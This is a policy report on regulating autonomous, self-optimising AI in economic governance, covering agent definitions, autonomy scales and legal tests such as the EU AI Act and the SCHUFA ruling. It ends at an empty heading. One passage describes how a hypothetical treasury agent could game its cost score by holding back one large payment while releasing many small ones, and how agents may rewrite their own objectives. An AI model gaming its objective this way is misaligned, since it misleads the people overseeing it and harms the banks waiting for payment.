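# Whether to bar autonomous, self-optimising AI from economic governance, and how autonomy is defined for regulation

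## What is meant by autonomous, self-optimising AI in economic governance

Economic governance consists of decisions that set or apply the rules, prices and flows of money on which other people depend. Governments and central banks make some of these decisions, and private firms make the rest. Software has carried out some of them for decades. Newer systems carry out a chain of decisions in pursuit of a goal, and some can rewrite the rule they follow as results come in. People disagree on whether the law should bar such systems from economic governance, admit them within limits, or regulate only their results.

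Economic governance includes decisions by public bodies. A central bank's committee sets the interest rate that influences mortgage payments, a tax authority calculates what a family owes and chooses which returns to audit, and a benefits office sets a monthly payment or stops it. It also includes decisions by private firms that perform core market functions. A lender accepts or refuses a bakery's loan application, a payment company blocks a transfer that looks like fraud, and a trading firm posts the prices at which pension funds buy and sell bonds. These firms hold no public office, but a shop that can't take card payments on a Saturday has about as much trouble trading as one that has lost its licence. A firm's choice of office furniture is not economic governance, since hardly anyone else depends on it.

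### Decision support, automated decisions and agents

Software can handle the bakery's loan application in different ways. In decision support, the system produces information or a recommendation, and a person decides and acts. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and issues non-binding guidance, gives an example in the June draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). A regional bank that lends to small businesses like the bakery uses a generative model to extract figures from the applicant's documents, draft an account of its credit and flag possible risks. The bank's credit approvers read the draft and decide. Preparing a preliminary proposal used to take more than a day and now takes 15 minutes, and the approvers rated more than 70% of the generated material as valuable for reference.

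In an automated decision, the output takes effect without a person deciding the individual case. The bakery gets the loan if its score is above the bank's cut-off and is refused if it is below. The Board reports that several banks have built models that approve or decline requests for credit, mostly for credit cards and car loans. An identical model may instead advise a loan officer, who then decides whether the bakery gets the loan.

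An AI agent pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a sequence of actions through software tools. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) describes how such a system breaks an objective into sub-tasks, selects and calls tools such as databases, observes the intermediate results and revises its approach. Given the goal of lending profitably to small firms, an agent might fetch a bakery's bank statements, find that a tax return is missing, email the owner for it, query a credit register, offer a smaller loan than the owner asked for and, once she accepts, pay out the money. No programmer specified that sequence in advance. An agent can take hundreds of steps, as the Financial Stability Board points out, and it can go wrong at any of them.

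Firms should recognise that agents do not reason as people do and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The Board's June draft suggested that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", but the Board dropped the idea from its final guidance of 15 October 2026, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

Autonomy is the degree to which a system selects and carries out actions without a human decision at the time of action. An agent may have little autonomy. For example, a bank can let an agent fetch all the information and send all the emails for a loan but require a signature before any money moves, so that a person still decides whether to lend. Several bodies have published scales for grading autonomy, and the law has its own tests for whether a person has really made a decision.

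### The self-optimising loop

A self-optimising system changes its own parameters, strategy, instructions or code in operation, to score better on an objective, and no person approves each change. It works in a loop of four steps:

1. It acts according to its current rule.
2. It observes the result.
3. It scores the result against the objective.
4. It changes the rule, and then acts again under the new one.

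One example is a hypothetical treasury agent that handles an ordinary problem for a bank, which is when to release payments to other banks. The bank makes and receives these payments through one account during the day. If it pays out early, the account may run low. Some debits, such as those from a clearing house, arrive without warning, and the bank has to borrow if the account can't cover them. If the bank waits, incoming payments will cover the outgoing ones, but late payments bring penalties. The agent watches the balance and releases a payment if at least £50 million would remain in the account afterwards. Otherwise, it holds the payment until more money arrives. The £50 million minimum is called the buffer, *B*.

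At the close of business the agent adds up what the day cost:

*C(B)* = borrowing charges + late-payment penalties

Suppose that with a buffer of £50 million the bank paid £3,000 in borrowing charges and £9,000 in penalties, £12,000 in all. That total alone does not show whether the buffer was too high or too low, so the agent replays the day's payments with other buffers. At £40 million, the borrowing charges would have risen to £5,000 and the penalties fallen to £4,000, for a total of £9,000. At £30 million, the charges would have been £10,000 and the penalties £1,000, for a total of £11,000. The agent picks £40 million without anyone approving the change, and the next morning it releases payments that it would have held the day before.

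This very simple optimiser has two weaknesses that more elaborate ones share. The score contains only the bank's own costs, so harm to another bank waiting for its money counts only as far as the penalties reflect it. The replay also assumes that everyone else's payments would have arrived at the same times whatever the agent did. If other banks adjust their payments according to when they get paid, the agent is tuning itself to a sequence of payments that could not have happened.

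A more capable agent could also find ways to score well without doing its job. If the penalty is a flat fee for each late payment, the agent can hold back one very large payment all day, release hundreds of small ones on time, and score very well even though most of the money hasn't moved. Engineers call this reward hacking. The Financial Stability Board lists it among the causes of erroneous actions by agents, and adds that agents can set or modify their own objectives based on what they learn from their surroundings. An agent that does so changes the measure in step three as well as the rule in step four.

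Many systems that learn are not self-optimising in this sense. A typical fraud or credit model is a locked system. It adjusts its parameters during training, on past cases with known outcomes, and then stays the same until a person releases a new version. An agent's behaviour can also change because of something outside the agent. The Board warns in its final guidance, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), that agents' actions and capabilities can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts, which staff may well supply.

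One real system comes close to the full loop. In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank whose agent looks for emerging fraud patterns around the clock and proposes new detection rules. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. The Board also credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with the same period a year before, though this comparison cannot separate the agent's effect from that of other changes. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every new rule before it goes live, so the system is not self-optimising by the definition above. It would become self-optimising if the bank removed that approval step, even with no other change to the software.

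### Why autonomy and self-optimisation are separate

A system can act alone without changing itself. Payroll software applies a tax formula to each salary, deducts the result and sends it to the tax authority. No official looks at the individual payslip, and the formula changes only when the legislature amends it. By contrast, an inflation forecasting model at a central bank might re-estimate its coefficients every month from its latest errors, with nobody approving the new values, but its output is only a chart in the briefing papers for the committee that sets the interest rate.

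The treasury agent combines both properties, and the bank could remove either one. The agent would still retune its buffer every night if a treasurer had to sign each payment, and it would still release payments by itself if the bank froze the buffer at £50 million. A treasurer who signs each payment will probably not notice the buffer sliding from £50 million to £20 million over a month, because each payment looks normal. Freezing the buffer would prevent that slide but would not stop a payment to the wrong account. A rule written for "autonomous AI" may therefore miss the drift, and a rule written for "self-learning AI" may miss the wrong payment.

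### How far such systems are in use

The most cited adoption figure comes from an online survey of financial firms, AI vendors and regulators that the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance ran between October 2025 and January 2026. It received 628 responses, including 352 from financial firms, of which 203 were fintechs (younger, digital-first companies) and 149 were traditional institutions. Of these firms, 52% reported active adoption of agentic AI, with 29% piloting it and 23% placing themselves in the two most advanced stages, "scaling" and "transforming". The adoption rate was 57% among fintechs, 45% among traditional institutions and 28% among regulators.

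The 52% figure may overstate how widely firms have adopted autonomous AI. Participation was voluntary, the Centre recruited partly through partner organisations and LinkedIn, and respondents assessed their own firms. The Centre cautions that firms more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond. The firms also skew small, with 37% employing fewer than 50 people. The definition, "autonomous agents capable of planning, tool use and iterative reasoning", is broad enough to include a coding assistant, so a firm trying one out counts towards the 52% just as a bank that lets agents move money does. Some 53% of the firms spend under $100,000 a year on AI, which suggests that much of this adoption consists of packaged tools. Still, the figure for serious deployment has some outside support. The Centre cites a report by the chipmaker NVIDIA in which 21% of financial institutions had agents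 in production, though NVIDIA sells the hardware that agents run on and benefits if adoption appears widespread.

The firms' uses of AI of all kinds support the same conclusion. Four of their five most common uses are back-office functions, led by process automation at 79%. Only 76 respondents reported any AI, including pilots, in treasury and the management of assets and liabilities, where the treasury agent would operate. Reinforcement learning, which most resembles the self-optimising loop because it adjusts a system's behaviour according to how its trials score, had 66 users. Even that figure is weak evidence of self-optimisation in operation, since developers can run the trials in a simulator and lock the system before release.

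Vendors' products are further along. The Centre asked vendors for the most advanced level of autonomy their products allow. Of the 143 that answered, 26% said the system acts while a person can intervene, and 24% said it runs fully autonomously. Products built for finance were more autonomous than general-purpose ones, which the Centre attributes to narrow, repeatable tasks such as monitoring transactions and sorting alerts. Customers may well run these products with more supervision than the products require.

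Official accounts describe financial firms as most cautious about AI where the stakes are highest. Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reported in June that firms already use agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. But the Financial Stability Board found that banks remain more cautious about using AI in front-office functions for core financial decisions, because the risks are higher and it is difficult to explain what a model did. It saw little evidence of generative AI trading fully autonomously, though firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare order instructions. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, similarly said that month in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research.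 The two accounts are probably not independent, since both cite the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body.

Both statements are consistent with some trades going ahead without a person's approval. Algorithmic and high-frequency trading programs, which the Board lists among current uses of AI in capital markets, send orders far faster than anyone could check them. Newer agents built on language models still rarely trade this way.

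Breeden warned that practice in trading "could change quickly", and the Financial Stability Board gave firms' growing interest in agents as one reason for strengthening its final guidance, CNA reported. In shopping and payments, Breeden observed, agents have so far mainly made recommendations while people carried out the transaction. Technology firms, payment systems and merchants are now working to automate that step.

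## Scales that grade autonomy

Engineers have graded the autonomy of machines since the 1970s, first for undersea vehicles and later for drones and cars. Since 2025 researchers have published several scales for AI agents. A regulator could use one to set a limit, for example by allowing a bank's payment agent to operate no higher than level 3. The scales measure different things, so what that limit would permit depends on which scale the regulator uses.

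### Scales for robots, drones and cars

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known early scale in 1978, in a report at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the remote control of undersea vehicles. It divides the work of choosing and carrying out an action between a person and a computer. Sheridan restated the ten levels in 2000 with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, roughly as follows:

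1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and determines for itself whether to inform the person.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

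Levels 2 to 4 are decision support, level 5 keeps a human in the loop, and from level 7 upwards the computer makes automated decisions. Level 6 looks much like level 5 but can work very differently. Suppose a bank's treasurer goes to lunch with a payment on her screen. At level 5 the payment waits until she comes back, but at level 6 the computer sends it after two minutes because nobody stopped it.

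Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added that a system may automate different parts of a task to different degrees. They split a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out) and gave each stage its own level of automation. The regional bank that uses a generative model to draft credit assessments has automated much of the first two stages and left the decision to its credit approvers. With a standing order for rent, the customer makes the decision and the bank's computer carries it out.

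In 2005 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a framework that grades unmanned vehicles on three axes: independence from people, complexity of the mission and difficulty of the environment. According to *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), NIST expected a fully autonomous system to accomplish its mission without human intervention, but only "within a defined scope". Under the NIST framework, payroll software would score high on independence and low on the other two axes.

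The best-known scale is for cars. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) first published it in 2014 and last updated it in 2021. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 the car helps with one function, such as steering, and at level 2 it helps with several at once while the driver keeps watching. A level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. A level 4 car needs no driver under its specified conditions, and a level 5 car needs none anywhere.

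The SAE calls those conditions the operational design domain. The domain might be motorways in dry weather, or a single route around a university campus. A shuttle that can drive only the campus route is still at level 4, so regulators can't tell much about a vehicle's abilities from its level without also knowing its domain. A payment agent could have a domain too, such as sterling payments below £5 million to banks on an approved list.

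### Scales for AI agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by the role it leaves to its user. The bakery's loan application can illustrate their five levels:

1. **Operator.** The loan officer runs the case and calls on the agent for particular jobs, such as summarising bank statements.
2. **Collaborator.** The officer and the agent share the planning and the work, and the officer can edit what the agent has done or take over.
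3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and runs the case, and asks the officer for advice and preferences along the way. She can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over.
4. **Approver.** The agent contacts the officer only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a signature for a consequential step.
5. **Observer.** The agent handles the case alone. The officer can read its log and use an emergency off-switch.

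Developers can choose among these levels without changing the agent's abilities. They can make a very capable agent ask permission before every step, or let a weak one run alone on a simple job. Feng and colleagues demonstrate this by taking one request, for a study of generative AI's effect on the American economy, through all five levels with the same model and tools. They therefore treat autonomy as a design decision, and suggest that outside bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may run.

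An "approver" at level 4 sees only the steps that the agent or its settings flag as consequential. An agent that needs permission for every action belongs at the bottom of the scale. A bank that tells its supervisor "a person approves the agent's actions" could be describing either arrangement.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapt the car levels to grade an agent by how much of the work it does without its principal, the person or group it acts for. An A.0 agent can act only as the principal dictates. An A.1 agent performs a single task by itself, and an A.2 agent performs a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take control. An A.3 agent does most tasks by itself but needs input on critical points, an A.4 agent does all of them by itself in certain circumstances, and an A.5 agent does all of them without oversight.

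They add separate scales for efficacy (how much an agent can affect its surroundings), complexity of goals and generality, which matter because systems with the same autonomy grade can differ greatly. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model given software tools, both get A.3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo gets only E.1 for efficacy, on a scale that runs to E.5, because it can affect only a game, while Claude gets E.3.

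The efficacy scale does not fit finance well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use finance to explain why efficacy matters, contrasting an AI adviser that recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions. But their grades depend partly on whether an agent works in a simulation, through human intermediaries or on physical objects. An electronic payment needs no human intermediary and moves no physical object, yet it can leave a firm unable to pay its staff. A financial supervisor who adopted the scale would have to add a category for such payments.

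A 2026 proposal from the oil company ExxonMobil grades what an agent can do separately from what its owner lets it do. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, give each system a capability level from C1 to C5 and an allowed autonomy level from A1 to A5. The second scale describes how much authority the organisation hands over:

- **A1:** A person does the work and calls the agent for single, bounded tasks.
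- **A2:** The agent advises, and people act.
- **A3:** The agent acts under supervision. Each action needs approval, or must be reversible, or must come with some means of limiting the damage.
- **A4:** People set goals and constraints beforehand and do not supervise the steps, even those that nobody can undo.
- **A5:** People set policy, and the agent runs operations under it.

Reviewers first assess capability, which sets the highest level they may allow. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, and choose a lower level if it is not. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should not deploy the system without redesigning it.

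ExxonMobil runs both of its example systems one level below the highest autonomy level they could operate at. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could run unsupervised at A4, but the company keeps it at A3 because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act at A3 but only advises, because installing the wrong equipment down a well is hard to undo. Zheng and colleagues say these deployments demonstrate the framework's effectiveness, but they give no figures on errors or accidents with or without it. The examples therefore show only that a large company can use the procedure.

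### Grading the treasury agent

The hypothetical treasury agent times a bank's payments. Suppose a treasurer chose its cost formula and can now only read its log and switch it off. Each of the three scales puts the agent at a different level.

| Scale | What it grades | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The person's role | 5 of 5 | The treasurer only observes |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | The range of tasks done alone | A.1, where A.5 is the top | The agent times payments, and staff do the rest of the treasury's work |
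| Zheng and colleagues | The authority delegated | A4, where A5 is the top | The agent makes payments that the bank may be unable to recall, towards a goal that people set |

A regulation that barred agents above level 3 from moving money would therefore stop this one under two of the scales and allow it under the other. The person's role is the smallest possible, because nobody approves or advises. The agent's range of tasks is also small, because it does not forecast cash, arrange borrowing or manage collateral, all of which a treasury must do. It has considerable authority over payments but none over the bank's policy.

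The A.1 grade is open to dispute because the scale does not specify what counts as "all tasks". An assessor who looked only at the timing of payments would find that the agent does the whole job in normal conditions, and might grade it A.4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AlphaGo A.3 although it plays only one game, which suggests that they judge a system within its own field. A bank that wanted a low grade would presumably define the field as broadly as it could.

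ExxonMobil's capability scale suits the treasury agent poorly for a different reason. The agent does little more reasoning than a simple forecasting model. Zheng and colleagues place such a model at C1, with a ceiling of A1, so a person would have to call the agent for each task. Payroll software would face the same ceiling, even though firms run it safely without supervision. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may have greater freedom within a tightly constrained scope, but their table of ceilings doesn't allow for this. The ceiling makes sense for a general-purpose agent that might misunderstand its job, but much less sense for a simple rule that always works the same way.

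Freezing the buffer would not change any of the three grades, so a limit on autonomy levels would do little to control self-optimisation. Zheng and colleagues suggest that organisations more concerned with learning and self-improvement could add capability levels for those two abilities.

### How to measure a level

An assessor can grade an agent's autonomy by reading its code, without running it. Cihon and colleagues tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for assembling agents from language models. They graded autonomy as low, middle or high on each of five attributes: the actions an agent can take, the environment it runs in, how agents interact with one another, how they involve people, and whether anyone can see what they are doing. Many of the clues are single settings, such as the one that determines whether an agent seeks human input after every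 step, only about when to stop, or never.

Eight of the ten applications got the highest grade for actions because they could run code, and so do almost anything software can do. Seven got the highest grade for human involvement, meaning that their agents never consulted the user. Three researchers graded every application, and the study measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Overall agreement was a respectable 0.64. It was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers add their own tools that AutoGen's standard settings do not show.

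That weakness matters for finance, where the ability to move money would often come from such a custom tool. The sample is small and consists of open-source software for developers, so banks' systems might be easier or harder to grade. An inspector would also need access to the code, which a bank or its vendor may not want to give.

Some facts about autonomy are not in the code. One agent in an application may talk to the user while several others run without any human input, so the presence of a person in the design is weak evidence of how autonomous the application is. Inspecting the code also doesn't show how people respond to the agent, or how its actions change the conditions it later faces. An inspector could see from the treasury agent's code that its buffer can move, but she would need to know which payments came in that month to find out that it had fallen from £50 million to £20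 million.

The other approach is to observe the agent working with a person. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If not, a standby user helps, at first only by approving or rejecting actions, and in later rounds by giving advice and sharing the work. The agent's level is the one at which it first reaches the success rate. Feng and colleagues report no trials of the method.

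Their test could give bad software a reassuring grade. Consider a payment agent so error-prone that it succeeds only when an expert works alongside it. The test would put it at level 2, yet a careless bank could still run it with nobody watching. The test measures how much help an agent needs, which is a matter of capability, although its designers define autonomy by how much user involvement the developer builds in. A user on standby in a laboratory is also likely to be more attentive than a treasurer with other work. To learn the treasurer's real role, a supervisor would need the bank's records of how many payments she examined and how many she stopped.

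### When a grade has legal consequences

The SAE describes its car levels as "technical rather than legal", and British lawmakers did not base the law on them when deciding who answers for a self-driving car's mistakes. In a joint report in 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, declined to tie their recommendations to an SAE level. They recommended a single legal threshold, which Parliament enacted in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

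A car passes the Act's self-driving test if it has a feature that is meant to let it travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that the car's equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that relies on a watchful driver therefore fails, however good its software. The result depends on place and circumstances, so a car may pass on motorways but not in towns.

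The government must authorise the car before it legally counts as self-driving. Each authorisation must specify where and when the feature qualifies, and whether it needs a "user-in-charge", a person in the car who can take control. While an authorised feature is driving, the user-in-charge generally commits no offence for how the car is driven, but the law still treats her as the driver for other purposes. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", has general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to meet the test's standard. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the car breaks traffic law.

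The Act also covers how responsibility passes from the car to a person. Some cars will issue a "transition demand", which requires the user-in-charge to take over by the end of a set period. The rules must aim to ensure that she has enough time to prepare, that the car drives safely in the meantime, and that it can handle her never responding. A payment agent could issue a similar demand when it reaches a limit, but a missing response would be harder to handle, because a car can usually pull over, whereas a payment agent that stops leaves other banks waiting for their money.

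Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a brief from a European think tank, applies the same logic to AI agents. It proposes five levels. Liability would rest mainly on the user at levels 1 to 3 and move towards developers at levels 4 and 5. Interface says British law relies on levels of autonomy, but this is only loosely true, since the Act contains one threshold and two modes of use.

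If less control always meant less liability, a bank could reduce its liability by removing its treasurer. Interface recognises this danger and argues that users should keep a duty of care when they choose and deploy an agent. It also points out that no public body authorises AI agents in the way the Act requires for cars. If a grade is used to decide who pays for a loss, someone independent needs to assign it, and the available methods of measuring autonomy are not yet reliable enough for that.

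Legal consequences also give people a reason to misdescribe their systems. Carmakers gain by making a car sound more autonomous than it is, and the two Commissions recommended new criminal offences against marketing that misleads drivers in this way. Banks would probably understate their systems' autonomy if high grades brought extra duties. A bank could report a low grade by employing someone just to click "approve".

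Nobody yet knows how well the British scheme works. The official text of the Act, updated to June 2026, still marks the whole part on authorisation as prospective, meaning it has not taken effect.

### Whether autonomy is one quantity

Critics of a single scale object that autonomy combines properties that can vary independently. Parasuraman and his colleagues had already split a task into stages in 2000, and NIST used three axes. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) treat autonomy as one of five dimensions on which agents differ, along with interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, pursuit of goals, and consistency over time. Adding such properties together would hide the differences that matter most to a regulator. A fraud filter that can only delay card payments might be graded as highly autonomous because it runs unsupervised, and an agent that can empty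 a company's account might get the same grade because of how much it can do.

Feng and colleagues reply by narrowing "autonomy" to mean how far an agent operates without the user's involvement. They use "agency" for its capacity to act, which depends on its tools. An agent that runs all day without supervision but has only a calculator therefore has more autonomy and less agency than one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise give every system a profile of four grades. On this view, the scales are sound as long as nobody reads an autonomy grade as a measure of danger.

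Their reply answers much of the objection, but even autonomy in this narrow sense is hard to rank. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click. Counting approvals would make the first more autonomous, but they suggest the answer may depend on which actions need approval. A bank would surely care more about approving one £20 million transfer than a hundred harmless searches.

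Zheng and colleagues found five levels workable at ExxonMobil, though they accept that other organisations may want more or fewer. They favour short scales because lawyers and risk managers must apply them alongside engineers, and staff may ignore a framework that is too complicated or apply it inconsistently. That is a good reason to use levels to sort a company's systems and decide which need a closer look, but a weaker one for writing them into law, where a firm's duties might depend on the difference between a 3 and a 4.

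The *Automated Vehicles Act* largely avoids the difficulty by attaching specific conditions to each authorisation. A supervisor could do the same for the treasury agent. The permission might cover sterling payments of up to £5 million to approved banks, require the buffer to stay between £40 million and £60 million, and require a treasurer to respond within ten minutes of an alert. The supervisor could check each condition without deciding whether the agent was at level 1, 4 or 5.

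## Legal tests that separate decision support from autonomous decision

Like the *Automated Vehicles Act*, most laws on automated decisions have a single threshold, and certain duties apply only to systems or decisions that meet it. According to the law firm Debevoise's briefing *CPPA Proposed Rulemaking Package Part 2* (2025), most regimes, including those of Brazil, the European Union and the United Kingdom, exclude decisions in which a person takes part. Australia and Canada also cover technology that helps a person decide. A recommendation that an official approves may therefore count as automated decision-making in Canada but not in Brazil.

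### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to machine-based systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Act contains no scale for these levels, and a system needs only some independence from people. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system meets this requirement if it works out a recommendation by itself, even when a person types in the data. Only systems that people operate entirely by hand fail to meet it. Decision support and automated decisions therefore both meet the autonomy requirement. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the Act is interpreted.

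The word "infers" excludes far more software than "autonomy" does. The Act does not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people, such as payroll software. The hypothetical treasury agent is harder to classify. People wrote its payment rule, but the agent works out the size of the buffer from each day's results. The Commission would exclude a system whose self-adjustments only make its computations more efficient. The treasury agent adjusts its own decision rule, so it probably counts as AI, even though it does little more than try a few numbers and keep the cheapest.

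The guidelines also mention logistic regression, a statistical method, among the traditional techniques that fall outside the definition. Many credit scorecards are logistic regressions, so a lender could argue that its scorecard isn't AI. That would be an odd result, given that the Act gives credit scoring special treatment.

A system can meet the Act's definition without optimising itself. Under the definition, a system "may" adapt after deployment, and the European Commission confirms that it does not have to. Freezing the treasury agent's buffer would not by itself take the agent outside the Act.

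A system's duties under the Act depend mainly on its purpose. The Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, and providers of those systems must manage risks, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it and override its output. The economic uses on the list include:

- assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, except to detect financial fraud;
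- assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance;
- deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them;
- hiring, managing and dismissing workers.

The list leaves out much of economic governance, including trading, banks' treasury operations, monetary policy, car insurance and loans to companies. If the bakery's owner is a sole trader, a system that scores her for a loan is probably high-risk, but if the bakery is a limited company, a system that scores only the company is probably not. Most tax administration seems to be outside the list too, although a tax credit that works as a welfare payment might count as a public benefit. The entry on critical infrastructure covers electricity, water, road traffic and digital networks but not payment systems.

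These gaps follow from the Act's purpose of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. A trading program that destabilises the bond market may do enormous damage without violating any particular person's rights. The Commission can add new uses to Annex III only within the areas it already lists, so adding trading or monetary policy would probably require new legislation.

A provider can keep its system out of the high-risk category by showing that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human decision. But this exemption is never available for a system that profiles individuals, meaning one that automatically evaluates people from their personal data. Credit scoring is profiling, so a company that sells credit scores can't avoid the Act's high-risk duties by arguing that its system only advises.

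The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The definition of an AI system has applied since February 2025.

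### "Solely" and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person keeps certain protections. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, these include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

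If "solely" is read literally, a bank could easily avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends and claiming that a person made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a version of this argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores and sells them to lenders.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that lenders made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated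 decision.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) reached its answer by applying Article 22's three conditions in turn:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble states that a decision "may include a measure" that significantly affects someone. The CJEU held that this is broad enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's computers produced the score automatically.
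3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The score therefore affected her significantly, whoever signed the letter.

The CJEU concluded that a credit score is itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that if only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it had calculated the score. The lender might have to explain, but generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how the score was calculated. The applicant would then generally be unable to get the explanation she had a right to.

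The ruling greatly weakens the defence that a system only advises. SCHUFA was a separate company from the bank and had no power to grant or refuse a loan, but this did not help it because the test was how much the score influenced the outcome. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* points out that having bank employees involved did not change the result either, since they followed the score almost every time. A supplier of scores on which lenders draw strongly now needs one of Article 22's exceptions and must be able to give applicants meaningful information about the logic of the score. The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

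It is less clear how far the ruling extends. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders use scores. That is normal in such a reference, but it means the CJEU did not examine evidence of how often banks overrule SCHUFA. Another lender could show that it treats the score as one factor among many. The argument about explanations is also weaker when the same company scores the applicant and decides on the loan. A bank that builds its own scoring model knows how the model works, so the applicant can get her explanation from the bank.

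The "draws strongly" test in SCHUFA has no numerical threshold. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, 200 of them with low scores. Its officers refuse 196 of those 200, or 98%. They also refuse 240 of the other 800 after reading the files. The officers clearly use their own judgement on the 800, but a low score is still practically a refusal. The finding in SCHUFA was about low scores, so the score could count as the decision for the 200 even though staff assess the other applications themselves.

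### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision has counted as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A decision would still be solely automated if an employee signed everything without reading it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. A minister can also specify, with Parliament's approval, which cases do or do not involve a person meaningfully.

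The Act also changed the consequences of failing the test. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British lender may now refuse loans automatically if it tells applicants about the decision, lets them make representations, provides human intervention on request and lets them contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information. The safeguards do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved in every decision, so lenders still have a reason to argue that their reviewers meet that standard.

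The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence the outcome. At level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer acts unless someone vetoes it in time, so an officer who is away from her desk still has an opportunity to intervene. The decision would therefore not count as entirely automated, but it is hard to see how she was meaningfully involved.

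Employers have often misjudged whether their tools support decisions or make them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions", according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Many of these employers had described their tools as decision support, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. A firm's own description of its system is therefore poor evidence of who makes the decisions, although the sample is small and banks have more experience with regulators than most recruiters do.

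### California's two approaches

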